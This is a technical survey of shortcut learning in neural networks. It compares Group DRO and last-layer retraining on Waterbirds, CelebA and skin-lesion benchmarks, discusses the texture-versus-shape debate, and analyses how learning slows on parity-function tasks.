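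Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and limits on how closely the network fits the training data. Large networks can fit every training image, and once all the losses are near zero, there is no worst group left to prioritise. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got the same 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy on CelebA from Group DRO as from ordinary training. Group DRO did better only when they added a much stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early.

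Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the validation set and takes one ordinary training run plus a few logistic regressions. It scores within about 3 points of Group DRO on all four benchmarks, higher on two and lower on two. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because both methods use the validation labels to choose settings but retraining also fits the final weights to the validation images. On Waterbirds, those images are much more balanced than the ones Group DRO trains on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.2 percent on Waterbirds, 80.7 on CelebA, 71.5 on MultiNLI and 58.0 on CivilComments.

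Part of that drop comes from reusing images that the extractor has already fitted. The activations for a rare training image differ from those for a new image of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the training images works less well on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this mismatch when they plotted the activations for Waterbirds, and it disappeared when they used images that the extractor had not trained on.

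Retraining raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected because the average weights groups by their training share, and landbirds on land make up 73 percent of the Waterbirds training set. The background is real evidence for those images, so a classifier that gives it less weight gets some easy ones wrong. If background and bird will still agree as often where the classifier is used, the original last layer is better.

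### Where Group DRO's gains come from

Group DRO changes every layer and last-layer retraining changes only one, so their similar scores suggest that changing the other layers matters less than one might expect. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by retraining the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent after ordinary training and 90.6 percent after Group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1 and 90.0 percent, respectively. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no method designed for robustness beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had new last layers.

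Retraining the last layer did not improve the best Group DRO networks, except on one dataset whose validation images came from later years than its training images. Group DRO had already found nearly the best weighting of the features. Its advantage over ordinary training came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, and only slightly from the features themselves.

Retraining the last layer also helps show whether long training has removed the core feature from the activations or only reduced its weight relative to the shortcut. Many Group DRO networks did worse on the worst group at the end of training than at an earlier point, but a new last layer mostly restored their accuracy. The core feature was still in the activations, so training had mainly changed its relative weight. Experiments with penalties on large weights gave a similar result. Ordinary training on CelebA without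 any penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings Izmailov and colleagues tried, about 5 points below the best, but it had the highest after the last layer was retrained.

In earlier runs, Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, penalty, batch size and image augmentation for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent. With new last layers, the same networks scored between 88.0 and 93.1 percent. Reliance on the background thus depends heavily on training details that barely affect how well the bird can be decoded.

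The choice of network and pretraining affected the features much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy before retraining was a good linear predictor of worst-group accuracy after retraining, but a much poorer predictor of worst-group accuracy before it. Before retraining, many Waterbirds networks scored around 20 percent on the worst group despite quite different averages. A network's average accuracy is therefore some guide to how well it represents the core feature, but a poor guide to how much it relies on that feature.

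### The pretraining objection

All of the main Waterbirds results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of many animals. These networks may have been able to recognise birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. If so, the results would be weak evidence about whether training on data with a shortcut teaches a network the core feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the pretraining or the training on the benchmark. The figures are worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining.

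| Feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the benchmark from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

For Waterbirds, the objection is largely right. The pretrained network gets within about 4 points of the full result without any Waterbirds training, and a network without pretraining scores barely above 50 percent on its worst group. For CelebA, the pattern is the opposite. A network that started from random weights improved from 39.8 to 85.0 percent after retraining. It learned whatever it encodes about hair colour from portraits in which gender was a shortcut.

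Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, since the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch, while CelebA has 162,770. This is plausible, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Results from smaller networks trained on the Dominoes images from random weights also support their explanation, because those networks still encoded the harder half in most conditions.

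Izmailov and colleagues found the same thing on Waterbirds. Their pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2 percent without any Waterbirds training and 92.9 percent with it. They also tested a larger network, ConvNext Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger dataset whose categories include many of the Waterbirds species. It reached 94.0 percent without Waterbirds training and 94.3 percent with it. They concluded that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well a method learns features, particularly with large-scale pretraining. On the other image datasets they tested, training on the dataset improved every network's features. On CelebA, for example, the best result was 88.3 percent without that training and 92.2 percent with it.

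The objection also weakens another result in the original paper. Kirichenko and colleagues trained extractors on data without the minority groups, then fitted new last layers on balanced sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9 to 89.9 percent, even though the extractor had trained on no conflict images. But an extractor trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7 percent, so most of that accuracy could have come from ImageNet pretraining. The comparison is rough because the two experiments fitted the last layer on different data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.7 to 89.0 percent, well above the 73.1 percent reached with pretraining alone. But the researchers removed only the blond men from CelebA. They kept the dark-haired women, who made up 44 percent of the original data, so many training images still went against the correlation between hair colour and gender.

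The Waterbirds results support a narrower claim, that ordinary training on data with a strong shortcut did not erase the bird features the network started with, even at 100 percent agreement between bird and background, but left an output that often followed the background. The network clearly contained the core feature and did not rely on it enough. However, the results are weak evidence that it learned that feature from the shortcut data.

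On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could decode the shortcut, gender, from the activations. In many of the networks, gender became harder to decode during training. Networks trained in the ordinary way still did far worse on blond men. A feature can therefore become harder to decode and still strongly influence the output.

### Why unbalanced data seemed to work

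Kirichenko and colleagues' version of last-layer retraining needs a group label for each validation image. In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that the method could help without these labels. They held back part of the training set, with its imbalance intact, and trained the new last layer on it. Worst-group accuracy still improved, which they called a "free lunch". This is surprising given the argument about the 3-and-1 network, because a last layer trained on data where the shortcut works 95 percent of the time should learn to use the shortcut again.

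*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why last-layer retraining works, and its initial explanation turned out to be wrong. That explanation began with neural collapse, a state that some networks reach after long training, in which the activations for all training examples of a class shrink towards the class average. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land would dominate the average for landbirds, so the last layer would separate averages that depend heavily on the background. Activations for new images do not collapse in this way, so a last layer trained on held-out images would learn from groups that are still spread out. Logistic regression without a penalty slowly approaches the boundary that maximizes the smallest margin, and under some conditions that boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

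The researchers checked each link. They measured collapse with the quantity

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how much activations vary within each class, Σ_B describes how far apart the class averages are, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that also works for matrices without an ordinary one. NC₁ approaches 0 when a network collapses. Computing it exactly would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory for a ResNet-50, so Hill and colleagues estimated it with random vectors. On the four benchmarks, NC₁ dropped in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly level. It had not approached 0 even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was of similar size on training and held-out images.

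The evidence did not support the other half of the explanation either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer was still far from the largest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with a correlation under 0.3 for every group on Waterbirds and close to zero or negative on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. They removed examples from each set separately until its ratio of minority to majority examples was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and kept the total amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out examples to the network with ordinary training. Retraining substantially improved performance on the worst group only when the held-out set was more balanced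 than the training set, and hurt it when the held-out set was less balanced. A last layer trained at a given ratio scored much like a whole network trained at that ratio. Averaged over the ratios, the correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

With the benchmarks' natural proportions and no balancing, retraining the last layer either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than the variation between runs. The gains in the 2023 experiments had come from hidden differences in balance. On Waterbirds, those experiments had fitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which has far more conflict images than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had compared retraining with a network trained using a poor method of balancing the classes, which left more room to improve.

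Balancing the classes also changes the balance of groups, even without group labels. About 15 percent of the CelebA portraits show blond people, and about 6 percent of those are men, so blond men make up roughly 1 percent of the data. If blond and non-blond portraits each make up half of the set, blond men rise to about 3 percent. This triples their influence on the fit, though their share is still far below the quarter they would have if all four groups were the same size.

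A method called Automatic Feature Reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gives the correct class and γ is a chosen constant. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9 from the same class. The network's errors are mostly on conflict images, so the method raises their share of the total weight without identifying them. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes.

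Part of the apparent advantage did hold up. When a poor balancing method had damaged a whole network's training, fitting a new last layer to class-balanced data could recover the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network. On CelebA, for instance, giving more weight to blond portraits throughout training worked badly, but retraining the last layer repaired the damage. The damage came from instability in training the whole network, which fitting a linear layer to fixed activations avoids.

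### Where the method stands in 2026

Hill and colleagues expect retraining without group labels to do no better than group-balanced retraining, since it only approximates that balance. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. The researchers explain this by citing earlier work showing that this dataset does best with extra majority examples. On MultiNLI, which is also the benchmark where the classes are already balanced, ordinary training beat every class-balanced or unbalanced version of retraining they tried.

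The method is still attractive when labelling groups is expensive, because a few hundred labelled examples may be enough and the computation takes little time. Someone still has to know what the shortcut is or have a stand-in, such as the network's own errors. Stronger networks score higher. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on that of CelebA with ConvNext Large, using only ordinary training and a new last layer. Those results date from 2022, and Hill and colleagues still used ResNet-50 and BERT, so neither paper shows how well the method works on the large language models of 2026. Its weaknesses are easier to see on medical images and ImageNet, where the shortcut is not a background that researchers pasted in.

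## Medical images and ImageNet: where last-layer retraining falls short

Waterbirds suits last-layer retraining because the shortcut is outside the bird and a pretrained network can recognise birds before training on the dataset. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which contains images of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant, is a harder case. The lesion is the core feature, and the shortcut is a coloured patch on the skin near it, which appears in nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

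Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 14,445 benign and 1,914 malignant images from the archive, then retrained its last layer with the procedure used on Waterbirds. That procedure needs images from every group, but no malignant image had a patch, so they pasted patches into 60 malignant images for the balanced set and 479 for the test set.

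| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The headline gain of 21 points is in accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the group that did worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch do worst, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by 13 points, from 64.4 to 77.7 percent.

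Some of the gain is probably unrelated to the patch. About 88 percent of the training images are benign, which biases the network towards predicting "benign", and any refit on balanced classes removes that bias. On images without a patch, the mean of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent. The new layer mostly reduced missed cancers by raising more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off in screening, but it doesn't show that the network got much better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

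The patch also still affects the network's output after retraining. A network that ignored the patch should do about equally well with and without it, but scores for both classes are 13 to 18 points higher when a patch is present. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the patches on benign lesions are real and those on malignant lesions are pasted in, so a last layer that could tell the two kinds apart could use the difference as a new shortcut.

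### Neurons that respond to both lesion and patch

Le and colleagues looked inside the network for the patch's remaining influence. The retrained last layer gave zero weight to 96 percent of the activations on the skin images, compared with 65 percent on Waterbirds, so its output on the skin images depended on about 80 of 2,048 neurons. To see what these neurons respond to, the researchers used class activation maps, which sum the neurons' responses at each position, weighted by the last layer. They showed maps for three benign lesions with patches. Retraining moved the emphasis towards the lesion in all three, but the patch still contributed to the score in two.

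Some neurons responded only to the patch, and the new layer had dropped them. Others responded only to the lesion. Mixed neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when one was present, and the new layer kept some of them.

A linear layer can sometimes separate features that neurons mix. If one neuron computes c + s and another c − s, where c is the core feature and s is the shortcut, adding them cancels the shortcut and leaves 2c. A neuron that switches is worse, because when a patch is present its activation no longer carries information about the lesion, and no weight can restore it. It is hard to judge how often this happens from a few hand-picked neurons, and the researchers warn that activation maps may be inaccurate.

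The same group later replaced the examples with a number. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, defined a spurious score for each neuron i, averaged over N images:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (part of neuron i's focus region that lies on the shortcut in image j) / (neuron i's whole focus region in image j)

A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80 percent of the region the neuron responds to most strongly belongs to the patch or the background. The researchers computed scores before and after last-layer retraining for a ResNet-18 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and uses units called attention heads to pass information between any two tiles, while a convolutional network such as a ResNet builds its features from neighbouring pixels.

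| Network and data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean score, before | Mean score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20 to 60 points while the scores hardly changed. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how neurons combine and does not remove the shortcut. The higher accuracies show that the output depends on the shortcut less than before. The score doesn't capture this because it measures which part of the image a neuron responds to, not how much weight the last layer gives that neuron or whether another neuron cancels it. Still, the network keeps the shortcut in its active neurons. This is avoidable, since PruSC, which removes connections throughout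 a trained network, reached 73 percent on the skin images with a mean score of 0.18.

In the ResNet-18, neuron scores on the skin images ran from 0 to 0.8, so some neurons clearly responded mainly to the patch. Setting the weights of those above 0.7 to zero raised worst-group accuracy only from 37 to 40 percent, which suggests that much of the shortcut was in the mixed neurons. The transformer's scores lay between about 0.1 and 0.4, with no such distinct group, and in one layer four of the twelve attention heads attended to the coloured patch while processing a tile that showed the lesion. This makes the shortcut and core feature harder to separate in single neurons. Yet the transformer gained the most from a new last layer on the skin images, 60 points against 34, so a lack of neurons specific to one feature does not by itself make the method fail.

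The two features also shared connections deeper in the convolutional network. The researchers searched the trained ResNet-18 for a smaller network, using data without the benign patch images, and found one in which the patch made almost no difference to accuracy. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to 49 percent, so the removed connections also carried information about cancer.

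### Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

A patch or a background has a definite place in the image, but texture covers the same pixels as the object. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by surface texture, while people go by shape. Their cue-conflict test uses 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. An algorithm called style transfer makes the combinations. The result is the shape bias:

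shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ counts the answers that match the shape and nₜ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new last layer could shift this balance. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which style transfer has replaced the original textures, so that only shape predicts the label. They compared the network with others trained in full.

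| Network | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| All layers | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| All layers | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| New last layer only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer on stylized images closed about a fifth of the gap between 21.4 and 81.4 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about shape that the original last layer underused, but far less than a network learns when shape is the only feature it can use. The same researchers also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network that used the background as a shortcut, which improved its accuracy on unusual backgrounds with only a small loss on the original images.

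The gap to 81.4 percent overstates what the frozen layers lack, because it also reflects the training data. A network trained in full on both kinds of image reached only 34.7 percent, hardly more than the new last layer, since texture still helps to classify ordinary photographs. Shape bias is also a poor measure of what the activations contain. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5 percent, slightly below that of a network trained only on ordinary images, yet it did much better than that network when adapted to detect objects, a task that depends on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layer can favour texture even when the features describe shape well.

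Refitting the last layer on both kinds of image raised the score on ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in other visual styles, from the ordinary network's 23.8 percent to 27.2 percent. Training the full network on the same data gave 27.6 percent. On images with added noise and other corruptions, refitting the last layer gained less than one point, while full training gained six.

### The dispute over texture bias

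Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the premise that these networks are inherently texture-biased. They argue that the cue-conflict images favour texture because it fills the background as well as the object, and a convolutional network adds up evidence from every position. The texture cue also includes colour and pieces of outline. People in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

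Their alternative is to weaken one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakens texture. Cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys local shape, while shuffling a 3 × 3 grid mostly disrupts the overall outline. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same images into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

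| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, because its performance drops most when local shape is removed. A modern training recipe, with stronger regularisation and more varied images, removes much of this weakness without changing the architecture. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, comes closest to people.

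These figures come from unequal reductions in texture and shape. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. That difference alone would make a network look more dependent on shape. The researchers acknowledge that the methods only reduce a feature, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

The two tests also measure different things, so both results can hold. When the ground and the animal conflict, the 3-and-1 network always follows the ground, but removing the ground leaves its accuracy at 100 percent. Likewise, a classifier can follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still classify well by shape when texture is weak. Burgert and colleagues make a good case against calling texture bias a fixed property of convolutional networks, but they have not shown that these networks follow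 shape when the two cues conflict.

The most recent paper, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), criticises both sides. It reports that people often can't recognise the cues in the cue-conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, participants agreed at 0.73 about the shapes and 0.29 about the textures. Convolutional networks choosing among all the ImageNet classes named the shape in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent, so the shape bias is calculated from a minority of their answers. Kim and colleagues say that the removal tests of Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for fine-grained texture either. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, and networks scored 46 percent on shape and 63 percent on texture. The shape and texture images come from different classes, such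 as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the difference doesn't directly measure preference.

One of their objections applies to the retraining result. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise even if the network uses shape no more than before. A network that gives 20 answers by shape and 80 by texture has a shape bias of 20 percent. If it loses half of its texture answers and gains no shape answers, its shape bias becomes 33 percent, which is nearly the same rise as retraining the last layer produced. Kirichenko and colleagues report the ratio but not the two counts, so the increase from 21.4 to 34.0 percent may partly reflect worse use of texture.

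### Which layers carry the damage

Retraining the last layer repairs less when more of the harm happens in earlier layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured where the harm happens in three convolutional networks and one transformer. They divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. Their datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with a digit blended into one corner of the photographs. Each dataset had a clean version, where the shortcut was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, where it matched the label in nearly every image.

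The researchers trained two networks side by side that shared some of their blocks. The shared blocks learned from one version of the data and the second network's remaining blocks learned from the other. This produces, for instance, a last layer that learns from clean images on top of an extractor that learns from skewed ones, with the same optimiser and the same number of steps. Let E(a, b) be the error on clean test images when the extractor learned from data a and the last layer from data b. The two measures for the extractor are then

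spurious feature encoding = E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, skewed)

core feature forgetting = E(skewed, clean) − E(clean, clean)

Encoding is the error that disappears when the extractor is trained on clean data and the last layer is still trained on skewed data. Forgetting is the error that remains when the last layer is trained on clean data but the extractor was trained on skewed data, so last-layer retraining can't repair it. The same definitions apply to any split of the network into earlier and later layers. Moving the split forward one block at a time gives each block's share of the total damage, E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, clean).

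Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deeper layers mostly forget the core feature. With the stronger of two correlations, the first four blocks accounted for less than 10 percent of forgetting in every network they fine-tuned. Encoding happened earlier in the network, though how early depended on the shortcut. For the digit in the corner, two early blocks of the transformer accounted for 80 percent of the encoding. For gender in CelebA, however, about 60 percent came from a deep block, the one just before the last layer, in all four networks.

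The final linear layer alone accounted for 67 to 88 percent of the damage from skewed training. That layer can only weight the features it receives, so "forgetting" is a misleading word for much of the damage, and a last layer trained on clean data would undo most of it. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, skewed training raised the error from 2.1 to 18.2 percent, and a clean last layer would bring it down to about 7 percent. The remaining third of the increase came almost entirely from the block before the last layer, where the core feature did become harder to use.

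The last layer alone was rarely the source of the problem. On Waterbirds and the CIFAR-10 images, a last layer trained on skewed data on top of a clean extractor did almost as well as one trained on clean data. It learned the shortcut only when the extractor had made it prominent. The researchers could not trace the damage to a single block either. In their single-block tests with the corner digits, training one block on skewed data and the others on clean data never produced more than 10 percent of the forgetting.

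The optimiser and the strength of the correlation affected how much a new last layer could recover. In the transformer on the corner digits, the share it recovered ranged from 64 percent, with AdamW and a weaker correlation, to 85 percent, with SGD and a stronger one. These conditions were favourable, since the new last layer was trained on a full-sized clean dataset.

### When a new last layer is not enough

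Last-layer retraining can't recover a core feature that the final activations no longer hold in a form a linear layer can use. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to earlier layers of frozen networks and compared them with last-layer retraining on data from the shifted test conditions. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on the worst group of MultiCelebA, a version of the portrait data with more groups. In vision transformers, the difference was about one point or less. Choosing the best of several layers slightly favours the earlier ones, but that effect is too small to explain a 16.8-point gap. The gap fits the results on digits paired with photographs, where the photograph was also easier to decode before the final layers.

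Neurons that switch from the lesion to the patch have a similar but smaller effect, because information about the lesion is missing only for images that contain a patch. Neither average accuracy nor a probe fitted mostly to images without a patch would reveal this loss.

Retraining can also fail when the activations contain the core feature but the balanced set is too small for the last layer to learn to use it. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues varied the number of labelled skin images. A ResNet-50 started at 33.5 percent accuracy on its worst group, malignant lesions with a patch.

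| Labelled images per group | New last layer | Muted shortcut units |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 30.3% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 58.4% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 74.8% |

With 25 or 50 images per group, retraining made the network worse. The method in the right-hand column leaves the last layer unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of units, few of which are active at a time, and switches off the 1 percent of units that correlate most with the patch. Its success with so few labels indicates that the network had already learned to judge the lesion well enough, and that retraining needed more data to make use of this. But in AlexNet, an older network, retraining with 200 images per group reached 66.1 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for switching off units. On Waterbirds, retraining the ResNet-50 with only 25 images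 per group raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9 to 78.4 percent.

Collecting more images does not help if no images of the missing group exist. Researchers had to paste patches onto images to supplement the skin archive, and balancing a dataset this way can introduce a new cue that separates the classes.

The last difficulty is that some shortcuts are also evidence for the correct class. The background doesn't determine whether a duck is a waterbird, but texture helps to define a honeycomb, so a last layer that stops using texture loses accuracy on ordinary photographs. In medical images, colour can be both a shortcut and evidence. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five medical datasets, removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most of them, much more than on everyday photographs. Doctors judge a mole partly by its colour, so a neuron that responds to colour may help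 the network recognise a melanoma and also respond to a coloured patch beside it.

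## Parity functions: how reliance moves during training

Parity functions make it easier to watch training shift a network's reliance between the shortcut and the core feature, because researchers can give each feature its own inputs and choose how hard each one is to learn. With photographs, the two features often share pixels and neurons, which makes the shift hard to watch.

A parity function multiplies several inputs that are each +1 or −1. The parity of (+1, −1, −1, −1) is −1, and flipping any one of the four inputs changes it to +1. A parity's degree is the number of inputs it multiplies. The XOR features mentioned earlier are parities of degree two, written with ones and zeros.

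The computation that gradient descent needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, because knowing only some of the inputs doesn't help predict the label. Someone who knows nine of the ten inputs of a degree-10 parity still has only a 50 percent chance of guessing the product, since the tenth input decides the sign. No single input correlates with the label, and neither does the product of any smaller group of the inputs.

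### A degree-4 shortcut and a degree-10 core

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used this property to build a dataset with a shortcut. Each example is a list of +1s and −1s. In the main parity experiment, the core feature is the parity of ten positions (degree 10), and the shortcut is the parity of four others (degree 4). The remaining positions are random noise. The label always equals the core parity. The agreement rate p, which the paper writes as λ, was 0.9 in this experiment.

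The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained by SGD on new examples at every step, so it could not memorise them.

The researchers tracked the correlation between the sign of the output and each feature on balanced inputs, where the two parities agree half of the time. A correlation of 1 means the output always matches the feature, and 0 means it matches no more often than chance. A network that follows only the shortcut has a shortcut correlation of 1 and a core correlation of 0. The researchers also used linear probes, refitting the last layer to predict each feature separately.

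The network's output first became fully correlated with the shortcut, while its correlation with the core feature stayed near zero. Later, some neurons started to respond to the core inputs, and the output then moved to the core feature. The shortcut only delayed learning of the core feature, even at an agreement rate of 0.99, where the network eventually fitted the core parity perfectly.

The delay depended on both features. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. Training time changed little until the agreement rate reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. When the number of examples was limited, the delay became a lasting loss of accuracy, and many parity runs ended with a low core correlation.

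The network learns the shortcut first because early training pushes it more strongly towards the shortcut's inputs. In the paper's analysis, the initial push towards a parity's inputs shrinks exponentially as the parity's degree rises. The push is also multiplied by p − ½ for the shortcut and by ½ for the core feature. A simple shortcut therefore has a large advantage when p is high but can lose it as p approaches ½, which may partly explain the threshold near 0.8.

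Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with staircase functions, which are closer to ordinary data because, unlike with parities, learning part of the function already improves predictions. A staircase adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and the label is the sign of the total. A network can learn the first term and use it to learn the next, so the computation needed grows only polynomially with the degree. With a staircase of degree 7 as the shortcut and one of degree 14 as the core, the two learning periods overlapped, which matters for the correction methods discussed below.

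### Why the core feature slows down

The slowdown comes from the usual loss. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer, so examples it already classifies correctly with confidence have little effect.

Suppose that part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest still contributes almost nothing. The best such network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of p, which corresponds to an output of log(p/(1 − p)) in the shortcut's direction. The push on the rest of the network then comes from two groups:

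- Agreeing examples make up a share p of the data, and the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 − p. Their total push is p(1 − p).
- Conflict examples make up a share 1 − p, and the network gives the wrong answer a probability of p. Their total push is (1 − p)p.

The sum is 2p(1 − p). If the shortcut and the label were unrelated, the network would start with a 50 percent guess on every example and the total push would be ½. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown factor that Qiu and colleagues prove:

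slowdown factor = 4p(1 − p)

The formula gives 0.36 at an agreement rate of 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. At 0.99, the network starts learning the core feature about 25 times more slowly than it would without the shortcut. A simpler shortcut does more harm because the network learns it sooner, so the core feature spends more of its training at the reduced rate.

The two groups influence training equally, even when one is 19 times as large as the other. The rest of the network therefore learns as if its data were balanced, but with a weaker signal, which explains why the network can still learn the core feature cleanly after it has learned the shortcut. At perfect agreement, the factor 4p(1 − p) is 0, which fits the Dominoes networks that ignored the photographs when digits and photographs always agreed. The formula applies only while the network has learned the shortcut and almost nothing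 about the core feature, and its smooth curve does not by itself produce a sharp threshold at 0.8.

### When the answers on conflict inputs change

To describe the later stages, Qiu and colleagues split the margin into a core part γ_c and a shortcut part γ_s, as in the network with weights of 3 and 1. The margin is γ_c + γ_s on agreeing inputs and γ_c − γ_s on conflict inputs. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a margin into a probability, the average loss is

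L = −p log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − p) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

The network's answer on conflict inputs changes from wrong to right when γ_c overtakes γ_s. To find that point, assume that the shortcut part always has the best value for the current core part. Agreeing inputs push γ_s up and conflict inputs push it down, and the best value is where the two pushes cancel:

p(1 − φ(γ_c + γ_s)) = (1 − p)(1 − φ(γ_c − γ_s))

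Solving this equation for γ_s gives

e^(γ_s) = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(2γ_c))] / [2(1 − p)e^(γ_c)]

The next table works this out for an agreement rate of 0.95. The numbers in this table and the one after it are calculations from the loss formula, not measurements from the paper.

| Core part γ_c | Best shortcut part γ_s | Margin on agreeing inputs | Margin on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
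| 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 3.17 | −1.17 |
| 1.81 | 1.81 | 3.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 4.57 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 7.48 | 4.52 |

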